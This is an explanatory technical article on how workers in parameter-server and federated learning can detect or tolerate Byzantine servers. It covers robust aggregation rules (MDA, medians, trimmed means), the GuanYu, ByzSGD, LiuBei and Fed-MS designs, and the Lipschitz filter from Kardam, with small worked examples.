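# Detecting malicious parameter servers from the worker side in distributed learning

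## What a malicious server can do and what a worker can observe

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. In its most common form, the parameter-server architecture, a machine called the parameter server, or server, keeps the model, while the other machines, called workers, do most of the computing. Each worker has some of the training data, fetches the current model, computes how the model should change to fit that data better, and sends the result to the server.

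Most research on faulty or hostile machines in distributed learning studies how a server can keep bad workers from spoiling the model. But workers get every model they work on from a server, which may itself have a failing memory chip, an intruder or a dishonest operator. In worker-side detection, a worker tries to tell from the models it receives whether the server has such a problem.

### A round of training

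A model is a vector θ of d numbers, its parameters. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on the training data, and stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Step t begins with a small random sample of the data, a mini-batch, which yields an estimate g_t of the gradient ∇L(θ_t), the vector along which the loss rises fastest. The parameters then move the other way:

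θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t

The learning rate η_t is a small positive number. The model moves a distance of η_t‖g_t‖, called the step length, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and loss L(θ) = θ²/2, so its gradient is θ. Training starts at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first gradient is 1, so the step length is 0.1 and the next model is θ = 0.9. The one after that is 0.81, and the models keep approaching zero, where the loss is lowest.

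Most of the computation goes into the gradient. The work grows with the number of parameters times the number b of examples in the mini-batch, but the examples contribute independently, so n workers can take b/n of them each. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard scheme. In each round, the server sends the parameters to the workers, and each worker sends back its gradient. The server then averages the gradients and applies the update formula.

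Federated learning keeps the two messages but leaves the data with their owners, who may be millions of phone users or a handful of hospitals. In the usual round, each client (the federated word for a worker) downloads the global model, does a set amount of local training and uploads its update. The server then combines the uploads, and the next round begins (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*). All of this makes it harder for a worker to predict what an honest server would send.

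For one thing, local training usually runs for several steps, so the upload is the difference between the model a worker received and the model it ended with. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used 30 local steps per round to train a language model of 72 billion parameters. Worker r uploads a compressed form of

Δ_r = θ_t − θ_{r,H}

where θ_{r,H} is its own model after H local steps. The next shared model is θ_t minus a constant α times the average of these differences. With H = 30 and α = 1, the one-parameter model above jumps in a single round from 1 to 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. Two honest models in a row can lie far apart.

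Federated data also differ from owner to owner. Suppose half the workers have data that pull the parameter toward 0, as above, and the other half have data that pull it toward 2. Starting from 1, the first half end their 30 steps at about 0.04 and the second half at about 1.96. An honest server averages these and sends back 1, the model everyone started from. Any single worker would see the same thing if the server had discarded the updates. When there are very many clients, the server uses only a sample of them each round, so a phone may receive one model and then nothing for weeks.

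### The Byzantine adversary

A Byzantine machine is one that may behave arbitrarily, whether because of a crash, a software bug, a hardware defect, lost messages or hacking. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the idea in 1982. It suits a worker because it treats all these causes alike, and a worker cannot see which one is responsible.

The usual analysis assumes that a single, powerful adversary controls all the Byzantine machines. For their system ByzSGD, El-Mhamdi and colleagues let the adversary see the full training datasets and every gradient and model sent over the network. For LiuBei, a system that the same group later merged into ByzSGD, *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) adds unlimited computing power and a private network among the Byzantine machines. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning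 in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the Byzantine machines can even see the server's random bits. But the adversary can send messages only from machines it controls, and honest machines can verify who sent a message, so it can neither impersonate them nor invent new machines.

A defence that works against an adversary that sees all the training data should also work against weaker ones. But such an adversary has no reason to steal the data, so any analysis of data theft has to assume an adversary that knows less.

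The defender also has to fix four numbers in advance: the number of workers n_w, the largest number of them that may be Byzantine f_w, and the same quantities for servers, n_ps and f_ps. The LiuBei experiments had 20 workers, up to 8 of them Byzantine, and 4 servers, 1 of them Byzantine. Combining these counts with the loss θ²/2, the starting point θ = 1 and the learning rate 0.1 gives a system small enough to check by hand. All honest workers in this system compute the same gradient, whereas gradients from real mini-batches would vary around the true one.

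These numbers satisfy LiuBei's requirements, n_w ≥ 2f_w + 1 and n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 1, which assume a synchronous network, where every honest reply arrives within a time limit. Without that limit, a slow machine looks the same as a silent Byzantine one, and more machines are needed. ByzSGD's asynchronous version requires n_w ≥ 3f_w + 1 and n_ps ≥ 3f_ps + 2, or at least 25 workers and 5 servers for the same numbers of Byzantine machines.

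### What a hostile server may want

A malicious server's crudest aim is to stop the learning. Sending nothing achieves little in a synchronous network, because workers notice the missing reply and can switch to another server if there is one. Sending meaningless values works better, as does sending θ = 1 in every round, so that the workers keep computing but the model never changes.

An adversary may instead want training to finish with a model it has chosen, such as one that is slightly worse than it should be or that works well except on one kind of input. This is easy with a single server, because whoever has hacked it "can write whatever it wants to the final model", as El Mhamdi and colleagues put it. The server can even send workers correctly computed models throughout training and then give customers a different one. Workers cannot detect this by checking the models they receive.

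A server may be able to extract workers' data without interfering with training. If a worker's data consist of one number x and its loss is (θ − x)²/2, its gradient is θ − x, and a server that knows θ recovers x by subtraction. Real gradients average over many examples and reveal less, so an adversary may first alter the model so that single examples can be recovered from the gradients. Detection depends on whether the server makes this alteration, because a worker can inspect the model it receives, but an honest model contains no evidence that the server is extracting data from the gradients.

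### Why the server's own defences do not cover the server

With plain averaging, one worker can push the model away from the optimum. If 19 workers send the gradient 1 and one sends −39, the average is −1 and the model moves from 1 to 1.1. Robust aggregation rules address this by limiting the influence of a minority of arbitrary vectors, but they run on the server. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an early paper on such rules, assumes a reliable server and notes in a footnote that replication can handle server failures. A hostile server can skip the rule, or apply it and discard the result. A worker that has seen only one of the 20 gradients cannot redo the calculation.

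The footnote refers to state machine replication, an old and well-understood technique. Several copies of the server agree exactly on every update and its order, so they act like one honest machine as long as enough of the copies are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the copies would have to exchange, and often resend, gradients and parameter vectors of several hundred megabytes, in a kind of training where the network is already the bottleneck. Among the models in the LiuBei experiments, a small digit classifier takes up 0.3 megabytes, and the image classifier ResNet-200, with about 63 million parameters, takes up 239 megabytes. Covenant-72B has over a thousand times as many parameters as ResNet-200.

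Agreement also takes several rounds of messages per training step, and these are slow outside a data centre. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters takes tens of minutes over a home connection, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Data volume is a weaker objection than this suggests, because servers can agree on short cryptographic digests instead of the vectors themselves, but they still need the extra rounds. El Mhamdi and colleagues also object that replication would require several workers to compute on the same batch of data, which is impossible when the data are private.

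Training also does not require servers to agree exactly. Servers whose models differ slightly can still reach a good final model, provided something keeps the differences from growing. ByzSGD and LiuBei both rely on this.

### Who distrusts the coordinator

In many deployments, nobody distrusts the server enough to build defences against it. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Every deployment they came across had a single trusted party that coordinated the training, and legal contracts governed the projects. A contract lets a hospital sue but, as Kuo and colleagues note, does not stop an attack. Contracts have still been enough for the collaborations to go ahead.

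In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, five pharmaceutical companies only partly trusted their coordinator, Apheris. They jointly trained a model that predicts how drug molecules sit in proteins, using structures that each company keeps secret from the other four and from Apheris. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company trained inside its own computing environment and sent out an update of roughly 2 gigabytes after every 10 optimizer steps. The companies rely on the coordinator to combine the updates correctly but do not let it see the data, so extraction is the obvious risk. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* mentions attack tests to confirm that the trained models do not leak data. These tests are run on the finished models, but a hostile coordinator could extract data much earlier, through the models it sends out during training.

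Anyone with suitable hardware may join the open training runs of 2026, and their builders have mostly dealt with the untrusted server by removing it. For Covenant-72B, a machine called a validator scores the workers' contributions and chooses which ones count in each round. Each participant downloads the chosen contributions and combines them itself. The validator never sends anyone a model, so a hostile one could bias the choice of contributions but could not insert its own parameters. In Agora's run, with 330 contributing machines over 40 days, workers average their parameters directly with one another, though a single gatekeeper program still admits each machine and assigns it a part of the model. In Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator of the Psyche training network is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

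Even without a server, participants in a nominally leaderless run may doubt whoever coordinates it. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), the company behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted the run, in April 2026, alleging that one of the network's founders still held authority over it. The complaint was about governance, not tampering with models.

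### What a worker has to go on

When a server does send the models, a worker cannot recompute the update because it never receives the other workers' gradients. It can only check whether the received model is plausible.

The worker first has the model θ_t from the last exchange and the gradient g_t that it computed at θ_t. Putting these into the update formula gives the worker's local estimate of the next model, which is 0.9 in the small system. If the server sends 3, the gap is 2.1, or 21 step lengths, and something is clearly wrong. A gap of half a step length would be harder to judge, since an honest server follows the combined gradient of many workers, which with real data never quite matches a single worker's gradient.

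The worker also has its data. Its job is to compute a gradient at the received model, and it can look at the result before sending it. At θ = 3 the loss is 4.5, against 0.5 at θ = 1. The change in the gradient can tell it more than the loss does, given an assumption about how fast gradients change. A loss has a Lipschitz gradient with constant l if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ l ‖θ − θ′‖

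In words, moving the model by some distance changes the gradient by at most l times that distance. For θ²/2 the gradient is θ, so l = 1 and the gradient changes by exactly the distance moved. For θ⁴/4 the gradient is θ³, and no single constant works everywhere. Between −1 and 1, l = 3 is enough, but between −10 and 10, l must be at least 300.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state their assumption as Lipschitz continuity of the loss itself, which is a different condition. For example, the gradient of the loss θ²/2 satisfies the inequality above, but the loss is not Lipschitz continuous because its slope grows without limit. The condition on the gradient is the relevant one for LiuBei's workers, because they divide a change in gradient by a change in model.

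A worker doesn't know the value of l for a neural network, so it has to estimate one from earlier models and the gradients it computed on them. Storing those models takes hundreds of megabytes each for a network like ResNet-200, but LiuBei's workers need only a list of past ratios, one number per round. If a bad model once got through, its ratio stays in the list and makes the list less reliable. A phone that takes part in only one round has no past ratios to use.

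Finally, a worker may be able to get copies of the model from other servers, or from other workers that received one in the same round. Federated projects between organisations often rule out both. They have one coordinator, and a participant in the interviews by Kuo and colleagues recalled outside partners who wanted to talk only to the coordinating firm, not to each other. In the small system, a worker that fetches the models from all four servers knows that at least three come from honest machines, but not which three.

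## Combining the models of several servers

A worker that holds models from four servers, at least three of them honest, can combine all four by a rule that limits the harm from a single bad model, without having to identify that model. Alternatively, it can save communication by fetching just one model and using the Lipschitz check and the distance check to decide whether to accept it. Combining came first, and the systems that use the checks still combine models at regular intervals.

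### Rules for combining vectors

Servers in both LiuBei and ByzSGD combine the workers' gradients by minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), a rule that goes back to robust statistics of the 1980s. Given n vectors, of which at most f are Byzantine, MDA computes the diameter of every subset of n − f vectors, which is the largest distance between any two vectors in the subset. It then averages the vectors in the subset with the smallest diameter.

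If the gradients are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9, and f = 1, leaving out the 9 gives a subset with a diameter of 0.3, while leaving out any other value gives a diameter of at least 7.9. MDA therefore averages the first four and returns 1.15, whereas the plain mean of all five is 2.72.

An attacker who knows the rule would send a value closer to the honest ones than 9. If it sends 1.39, the subset without 1.0 has a diameter of 0.29, so MDA drops an honest gradient, keeps the attacker's and returns about 1.25. The attacker cannot shift the output much further. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, if n ≥ 2f + 1, the output is no farther from some honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. The chosen subset has more than f members, so at least one is honest. Its diameter cannot exceed that of the honest gradients, because MDA could have chosen a subset of only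 honest gradients. Every member is therefore within that distance of the honest one, and so is their average.

The number of subsets grows quickly, reaching 125,970 with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, although MDA has to compute only 190 distances between pairs of gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this amount of computation because the network, not the processor, limits training speed.

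For models, the same systems use medians. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of values is even. Mean-around-median averages the n − f values closest to the median for each parameter. LiuBei takes this rule from *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), which proposed three rules based on the median. *dSTAR* (2024) describes a similar rule called TrMean.

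Here are four models with two parameters each, and what the rules make of them when f = 1:

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest server A | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| Honest server B | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| Honest server C | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Byzantine server | 7 | −50 |
| Plain mean | 2.43 | −10.93 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.915 | 2.05 |
| Mean-around-median | 0.903 | 2.1 |

In this case, mean-around-median returns exactly the average of the three honest models. However, it gives a careful attacker slightly more influence than the median does. If the Byzantine server sends 0.94 for the first parameter, that value replaces the honest 0.88 in the average and the result rises to 0.923, while the median stays at 0.915.

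No server sent the median model (0.915, 2.05). This is harmless when the honest models are nearly equal. But a neural network assembled from the parameters of very different networks would probably be useless, so servers that rely on medians need some way to keep their models close to one another.

### GuanYu and asynchronous ByzSGD

GuanYu was the first system of this kind. El-Mhamdi and colleagues described it in the first version of their paper in May 2019 and replaced it with ByzSGD in the June 2020 revision. In November 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues knew of no other system that tolerated both Byzantine workers and Byzantine servers.

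GuanYu assumes an asynchronous network, and each training step takes three rounds of messages. The servers send their models to the workers, and each worker takes the median of these models and computes its gradient at that median. The workers send their gradients to the servers, which combine them with a robust rule and update their models. The servers then send the new models to one another, and each takes the median again.

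El Mhamdi and colleagues raise two objections to GuanYu. It adds a third round to the two that each step of ordinary training needs, and this extra round takes substantial resources when models are large. Its analysis also assumes a limit on how far apart the honest servers' models can be, but a given training run isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit.

Asynchronous ByzSGD keeps the workers' medians but lets the servers skip most of their exchanges. In an ordinary step:

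1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker waits for the first q_ps models to arrive, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a gradient at that point.
3. Each worker sends the gradient to every server.
4. Each server waits for the first q_w gradients, combines them by MDA and updates its model.

Every T steps, a gather step follows the update. Each server sends its model to all the others and then replaces its own with the median of the first q_ps models it has.

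The quorum q_ps, the number of models a machine waits for, must lie between 2f_ps + 2 and n_ps − f_ps. Byzantine servers may never reply, so a machine that required more replies than the upper limit could wait forever. The lower limit depends on how medians bring models together.

### Why medians draw honest models together

Suppose four honest servers have the values 0.86, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.94 for some parameter, and a fifth server is Byzantine. Each honest server takes the median of four values, including its own. The Byzantine server may send −100 to some of them and 100 to others. The lowest median it can cause is 0.87, from the values −100, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.92, and the highest is 0.93. The exchange therefore narrows the range of the honest values from 0.08 to at most 0.06.

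Most of the four values are honest, so the median stays within the range of the honest values, whatever the Byzantine server sends. A quorum of 2f_ps + 1, here three, would be enough to guarantee this, but the first server might then receive −100 and 0.88, and its median would be 0.86, the value it started with. With a fourth value, the median is the average of the two middle values, which moves the outermost servers' values toward the others.

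An exchange does not always bring the honest servers closer together. If the honest values are 0.86, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.94, the Byzantine server can keep each pair where it is whenever the four values that each server counts include the Byzantine one and both values of the server's own pair. A server at 0.86 may then have −100, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.94, whose median is still 0.86. If every honest server instead counts the four honest values, they all reach 0.90. The proof therefore has to assume that every possible pattern of deliveries has a probability of at least some ρ > 0. Each exchange then multiplies the expected gap between the highest and lowest honest values by at most 1 − ρ/4.

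This guarantee is weak. In the five-server example, each honest server can receive its messages in four combinations, so there are 256 possible patterns across the four honest servers. ρ is therefore at most 1/256, and the guaranteed shrinkage is less than 0.1% per exchange, though the shrinkage should typically be far larger. ByzSGD's adversary controls only its own machines, but the usual model of an asynchronous network also lets the adversary delay honest messages, which would break the assumption.

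Training meanwhile pushes the models apart again, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. If the learning rate falls toward zero, the effect of the medians eventually outweighs that of training, and the honest models converge.

ByzSGD's quorum must be at least 2f_ps + 2 and at most n_ps − f_ps, so n_ps must be at least 3f_ps + 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give this number in their main text but 3f_ps + 1 in an appendix. With one Byzantine server, 3f_ps + 1 gives four servers, and each machine would have to wait for at least four replies but at most three, which is impossible. In a synchronous network, 3f_ps + 1 is enough because a machine can wait for all four.

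The contraction proof requires more servers because one of its steps limits the quorum to half the number of honest servers. This takes at least 5f_ps + 4 servers, or nine if one is Byzantine. A simpler argument applies to five servers, one of them Byzantine. A quorum of four may consist of the four honest models, and whenever all the honest servers receive that quorum, they compute the same median.

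### How long servers can go without a gather step

If all workers were honest and every gradient arrived, honest servers would always have identical models, because they start from the same model, receive the same gradients and apply the same rule. But a Byzantine worker can send different gradients to different servers, each chosen so that MDA keeps it.

The derivation of T bounds how far apart two servers' models can move in one step. Let G be the largest distance between any two honest gradients in a step. The MDA result at each server lies within G of some honest gradient. For any two servers, those honest gradients are at most G apart, so the two results differ by at most 3G. Each server multiplies its result by the learning rate η_t, so one step moves the two models apart by at most 3η_t G.

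Now suppose that no two honest models are ever more than a distance D apart. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant l, gradients computed at two such models differ by at most lD. The learning rate never exceeds its first value η₁, so after T steps the distance between two honest servers' models is at most

3 η₁ l D T

To keep this below D, as supposed, T must satisfy

T ≤ 1/(3 l η₁)

D no longer appears, so the limit depends only on the loss and the first learning rate. In the small system from the previous section, with l = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the servers need a gather step at least every three steps. The experiments with LiuBei and ByzSGD used T = 333, which implies that lη₁ is about 0.001. If the true l were ten times the value used to set T, the limit would be 33.

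This limit is probably too high. The derivation accounts for differences between the workers' models but not for mini-batch noise, which makes even workers with the same model compute different gradients. A later lemma in the same paper includes a term for this noise. If the noise contributes as much to G as the differences between models do, the safe value of T halves, from 333 to 166. The derivation also assumes that the servers start out with identical models. This is true when training begins, but after a gather step in which a Byzantine server sent each of them something different, their models are only close to each other.

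El-Mhamdi and colleagues present 1/(3lη₁) as a maximum, so servers may exchange models more often. The gather step improves on GuanYu by enforcing the limit on the distance between honest models; in GuanYu, that limit was an assumption. However, l must be known before training starts, because the servers calculate T at the outset.

Workers check single models in LiuBei and the synchronous version of ByzSGD, but both methods also rely on the gather step. The workers take part in this step too. Once every T steps, each worker fetches the models of all servers and combines them without checking any. In LiuBei, servers and workers both use mean-around-median to combine the models. The ByzSGD paper describes using the median, although its pseudocode for the worker still contains mean-around-median, apparently left over from LiuBei.

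### Servers and messages

In a synchronous network, a worker that combines models at every step needs only an honest majority of servers (n_ps > 2f_ps), but it has to fetch a model from every server each time. A worker that checks models fetches one and contacts another server only if it rejects that model. Checking requires n_ps > 3f_ps because the Lipschitz check compares each model with earlier ones, and Byzantine servers can try to distort that comparison.

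| Design | Network | Least number of servers | With one Byzantine server | Models per worker in an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining at every step | Synchronous | 2f_ps + 1 | 3 | all n_ps |
| Checking, LiuBei | Synchronous | 3f_ps + 1 | 4 | 1, at most f_ps + 1 |
| Checking, synchronous ByzSGD | Synchronous | 3f_ps + 2 in the main text, 3f_ps + 1 in the appendix | 5 or 4 | 1, at most f_ps + 1 |
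| Combining, asynchronous ByzSGD | Asynchronous | 3f_ps + 2 | 5 | the first q_ps to arrive |

In the LiuBei experiments, GuanYu also needed five servers to tolerate one Byzantine server. The limit of f_ps + 1 models holds only if workers never reject an honest model, since each false rejection requires another download.

The saving is smaller when gradients are counted too. In all these designs, every worker sends its gradient to every server, and a gradient is as large as a model. With one Byzantine server, a worker that combines models at every step downloads three models and uploads three gradients, or six vectors in total. With checks, a worker uploads four gradients and downloads 1.25 models on average, because one first attempt in four goes to the Byzantine server. The total is then 5.25 vectors, a saving of one eighth. For ResNet-200, this reduces the traffic per worker and step from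 about 1.4 to 1.3 gigabytes.

But the servers' connections are more likely to be the bottleneck, and they benefit more. With 20 workers, a server whose model every worker fetches sends 20 models and receives 20 gradients in each step. If every worker fetches from only one of four servers, and no server misbehaves, each server sends 5 models and receives 20 gradients, or 25 vectors instead of 40. Training could then run 60% faster if the network were the only limit. The measured speedups are close to this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured up to 70% more updates per second for synchronous ByzSGD than for the asynchronous version, with the largest gains on the largest models. El Mhamdi and colleagues report about the same advantage for LiuBei over GuanYu, though GuanYu's third round of messages must account for some of it.

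Gather steps add little to these totals. With four servers and T = 333, each server sends its model to the three others once every 333 steps, and each worker fetches three extra models.

Asynchronous ByzSGD needs no time limit on messages, but this lowers its throughput. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 28% to 220% compared with ordinary TensorFlow training on a single trusted server, against 24% to 176% for the synchronous version. Declaring fewer Byzantine machines also slows training, because each machine then waits for more replies before continuing.

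Using several servers also weakens privacy. A worker that sends its gradient to four servers exposes it to four machines instead of one, and a single hostile server among them sees every gradient. But combining the models prevents that server from choosing the model on which the worker computes the gradient, which helps against data-extraction attacks that depend on an altered model.

### Federated learning with several servers

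GuanYu and ByzSGD were built for workers that send a gradient after every step and whose data all come from the same distribution. *Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses the federated case, with servers at the edge of a mobile network. These servers are often outdoors, where an attacker can reach them more easily than in a data centre.

In Fed-MS, each client trains for several local steps and then uploads its model to one randomly chosen server, so the uploads require no more communication than with a single server. Each honest server averages the models it receives and sends the result to all clients. Each client then takes a trimmed mean of the servers' models. For every parameter, it discards the B largest and B smallest values, where B is the maximum number of Byzantine servers, and averages the rest. If B is 1 and the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the client discards 1 and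 5 and gets 3.

In Fed-MS, the servers never exchange models, so there is no gather step. Honest servers' models differ because each server averages a different random group of clients, but the clients' trimmed means bring training back to nearly the same point in every round. The trimmed mean works only if more than half of the servers are honest. Qi and colleagues write the condition as B ≤ P/2, where B of the P servers are Byzantine, but if exactly half were Byzantine, trimming would leave nothing to average.

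Their bound on the error from trimming is proportional to P/(P − 2B)², so it grows quickly as the Byzantine servers approach half of the total. With ten servers, the bound is nine times as large when four are Byzantine as when two are. They also prove that the expected loss approaches its minimum at a rate of one over the number of rounds. That proof assumes the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks.

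Qi and colleagues tested Fed-MS in a simulation with 50 clients and 10 servers, training the small image classifier MobileNet V2 on the CIFAR-10 images. Two servers were Byzantine and used one of four attacks:

- adding random noise to the correct model
- replacing the model with random numbers between −10 and 10
- undoing 60% of the latest change to the model
- sending the model from two rounds earlier

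After 60 epochs the clients' models classified 73% to 76% of the test images correctly, about the same as without any attack. The abstract's figure of "at least 76%" is actually the top of this range. Without a defence, accuracy ended below 20% both when the malicious servers sent random numbers and when they undid part of each round's progress. The second result is surprising, because if a fifth of the servers undo 60% of a round's progress, averaging all the models should still preserve 88% of it. The simulation may have run a different attack from the one in the printed formula.

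A variant that trimmed only one server's worth of values on each side also ended below 20% under those two attacks when two servers were Byzantine. Clients therefore have to allow for enough Byzantine servers in advance, as LiuBei's workers do. In a separate test with noise attacks, Fed-MS stayed at about 75% with up to three Byzantine servers out of ten, while undefended training fell from 48% with one to 25% with three. Fed-MS was less accurate when the clients' data differed more, reaching about 70% with the most uneven split of the images, roughly 8 points less than with a nearly even split.

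Fed-MS depends on all clients being honest. Honest servers take a plain average of the models they receive, about five each in the simulation, so one hostile client can ruin the model of whichever server it picks. If two servers are already Byzantine and clients trim two values on each side, one hostile client produces a third bad model, one more than the trimming can tolerate. Qi and colleagues leave the combination of hostile clients and hostile servers to future work. ByzSGD handles this combination by having servers apply MDA to gradients from all the workers, but this brings back the communication load of sending every gradient to every server.

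*Fantastyc* (2024), a design for federated learning on a blockchain, considers both kinds of attacker. Its servers combine models among themselves and vote for those that lie within a small distance of one another. The paper also considers having clients fetch the models of several servers from the blockchain's shared ledger and combine them by a robust rule, much as in ByzSGD. It chooses the vote because this spares the clients the computation and tolerates more faulty machines. However, the servers have to coordinate in every round, while ByzSGD requires this only once every T steps.

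## Checking how sharply the gradient changes

A worker that fetches only one model cannot combine it with others, so it needs a test that works on one model at a time. LiuBei's Lipschitz check adapts such a test from Kardam, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. In Kardam, a trusted server tests the gradients of untrusted workers.

### Kardam's filter for gradients

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, designed Kardam for asynchronous training, where the server updates the model as soon as any gradient arrives. Rules like MDA need many gradients at once, so they are no use here. Instead, Kardam's server measures how much the gradient has changed since the last update, relative to how far the model has moved. For a gradient g_p from worker p, it calculates

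‖g_p − g_q‖ / ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖

where g_q is the gradient it used for the last update, which took the model from θ_{t−1} to θ_t. If the loss has a Lipschitz gradient with constant l, and the gradients are exact and up to date, this ratio cannot exceed l.

The server does not have the value of l, so it sets its limit using ratios from the workers. Each worker calculates the same kind of ratio from its last two gradients and the models it computed them on. If f of the n workers may be Byzantine, the server accepts g_p when the ratio for g_p is no higher than the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' ratios. With ten workers, three of which may be Byzantine, the limit is the seventh smallest ratio.

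Byzantine workers can report false ratios, but they cannot push the limit outside the range of the honest ones. If the three Byzantine workers report enormous values, the seventh smallest ratio is the largest honest one. If they report zeros, the seventh smallest is the fourth smallest of the seven honest ratios.

The filter discards honest gradients by design. Even if all ten workers are honest, about three in ten gradients should exceed the limit. Damaskinos and colleagues measured losses of 19.6% and 27.9% in runs without an attack, depending on how strongly the server discounted gradients from outdated models. They also had three of the ten workers send −10 times their true gradient, and Kardam rejected all of these. They did not report how many honest gradients it rejected during the attack.

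Kardam also has a frequency filter, which keeps fast Byzantine workers from flooding the server. It ensures that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls this filter too harsh for asynchronous systems, a concern Damaskinos and colleagues had raised themselves in a footnote.

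### Later tests of Kardam

In *Zeno++*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) repeated the −10 attack on an image classifier with ten workers. Kardam again rejected all the Byzantine gradients, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. The resulting model was worse than one that the server trained alone on 2,500 images. Xie and colleagues advise against using Kardam at all.

Xie and colleagues tested Kardam with four or eight Byzantine workers out of ten, although it requires fewer than a third to be Byzantine. They also point out that their Byzantine workers could send long unbroken runs of gradients, which they say violates one of Kardam's assumptions. According to Damaskinos and colleagues, however, the frequency filter is meant to limit such runs.

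*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) reports more damaging results, because only 3 of its 30 workers were Byzantine. With the same attack and the correct number declared, the Lipschitz filter rejected 41.0% of the honest gradients and 40.3% of the Byzantine ones, so a rejection was almost no help in identifying who had sent the gradient. The frequency filter removed about another tenth of each kind, and training did not converge. Declaring 14 Byzantine workers instead of 3 raised the total rejected to 89% of each kind. Without an attack, training with Kardam worked almost as well as undefended asynchronous training but took about 30% longer.

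It is unclear why Kardam caught every Byzantine gradient in two of these studies but only half of them in the third, by Yang and Li. They used mini-batches of 25 examples, compared with 100 and 128 in the other two, and twice cut the learning rate tenfold during training. Kardam also compares each gradient with the last one it accepted, which may have contributed. Once it accepts a gradient of −10g, the next −10g looks normal and an honest gradient looks like the outlier.

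LiuBei's workers also compare each new gradient with the one from the last model they accepted, and their gradients are noisy too, although LiuBei has no frequency filter and its synchronous workers do not use outdated models.

### The check a worker runs

El Mhamdi and colleagues apply Kardam's idea to models, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues keep the formula unchanged in synchronous ByzSGD. A worker that has the model θ_t and its gradient g_t does the following:

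1. It calculates its local estimate, θ_local = θ_t − η_t g_t.
2. It fetches a model from one server and computes the gradient g_{t+1} at that model.
3. It calculates k = ‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖ / ‖θ_local − θ_t‖.
4. It accepts the model if k is no higher than the (n_ps − f_ps)/n_ps quantile of its past values of k.

With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the limit is the 75% quantile. Checking a model that the worker accepts adds almost no work, because the worker needs the gradient g_{t+1} anyway. If the worker rejects the model, it has wasted both the download and the gradient computation.

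Neither paper gives a worked example. In the small system, the denominator of k is the distance from the old model, 1, to the local estimate, 0.9. It is therefore 0.1, whatever the server sends:

| Received model | Gradient there | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, from an honest server | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, the old model again | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1, a step in the wrong direction | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5, a random value | 5 | 40 |

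All past honest values of k are 1 in this system, so the worker correctly accepts 0.9 and rejects 5. But it also accepts the old model and the step in the wrong direction.

The formula for k contains only lengths, so a change in the gradient gives the same k whichever way it points. The Lipschitz check can therefore miss a nearby model that lies opposite to the direction that lowers the loss, as the value for 1.1 shows, although El Mhamdi and colleagues state that the check catches such a model.

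Xie and colleagues' alternative to Kardam does test direction, by having the server compare each gradient with one that it computes on held-out data. The test rejected about half of the honest gradients in their image experiments, though only about a tenth in a language experiment. A worker could run a similar test on models by multiplying its gradient by the model's change. The product is −0.1 for the model 0.9 and +0.1 for 1.1, and a positive product means that the loss on the worker's own data is rising. Neither LiuBei nor ByzSGD includes such a test.

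### A limit taken from the worker's own past

Kardam computes its quantile across many workers at about the same time, while a LiuBei worker computes its quantile from its own history. The worker's check therefore doesn't depend on other machines, but the limit can be out of date.

If k fluctuates without any trend and every server is honest, a quarter of new values lie above the 75% quantile of the old ones, so the worker rejects one honest model in four. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that the check passes n_ps − f_ps of every n_ps models on average, but they recorded far fewer false rejections in their experiments. That could happen if k falls during training, because the high early values then keep the limit high.

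El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the list as containing all previous values, but they do not say whether it includes those of rejected models. This matters a lot because if the worker stores only accepted values, every new entry is at or below the current limit, so the limit tends to fall. For example, a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 8 has a limit of 6. After the worker accepts models with k of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the list has twelve entries and the limit is 5. Over thousands of steps, the worker would reject more and more honest models.

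Storing every value avoids this, and it explains the choice of quantile. Workers contact the servers in turn, so with one Byzantine server out of four, about a quarter of first attempts go to it. If it sends random models, the huge values they produce fill the top quarter of the list, and the limit settles near the largest honest value. But storing every value also lets the Byzantine server influence the limit through the values its models produce.

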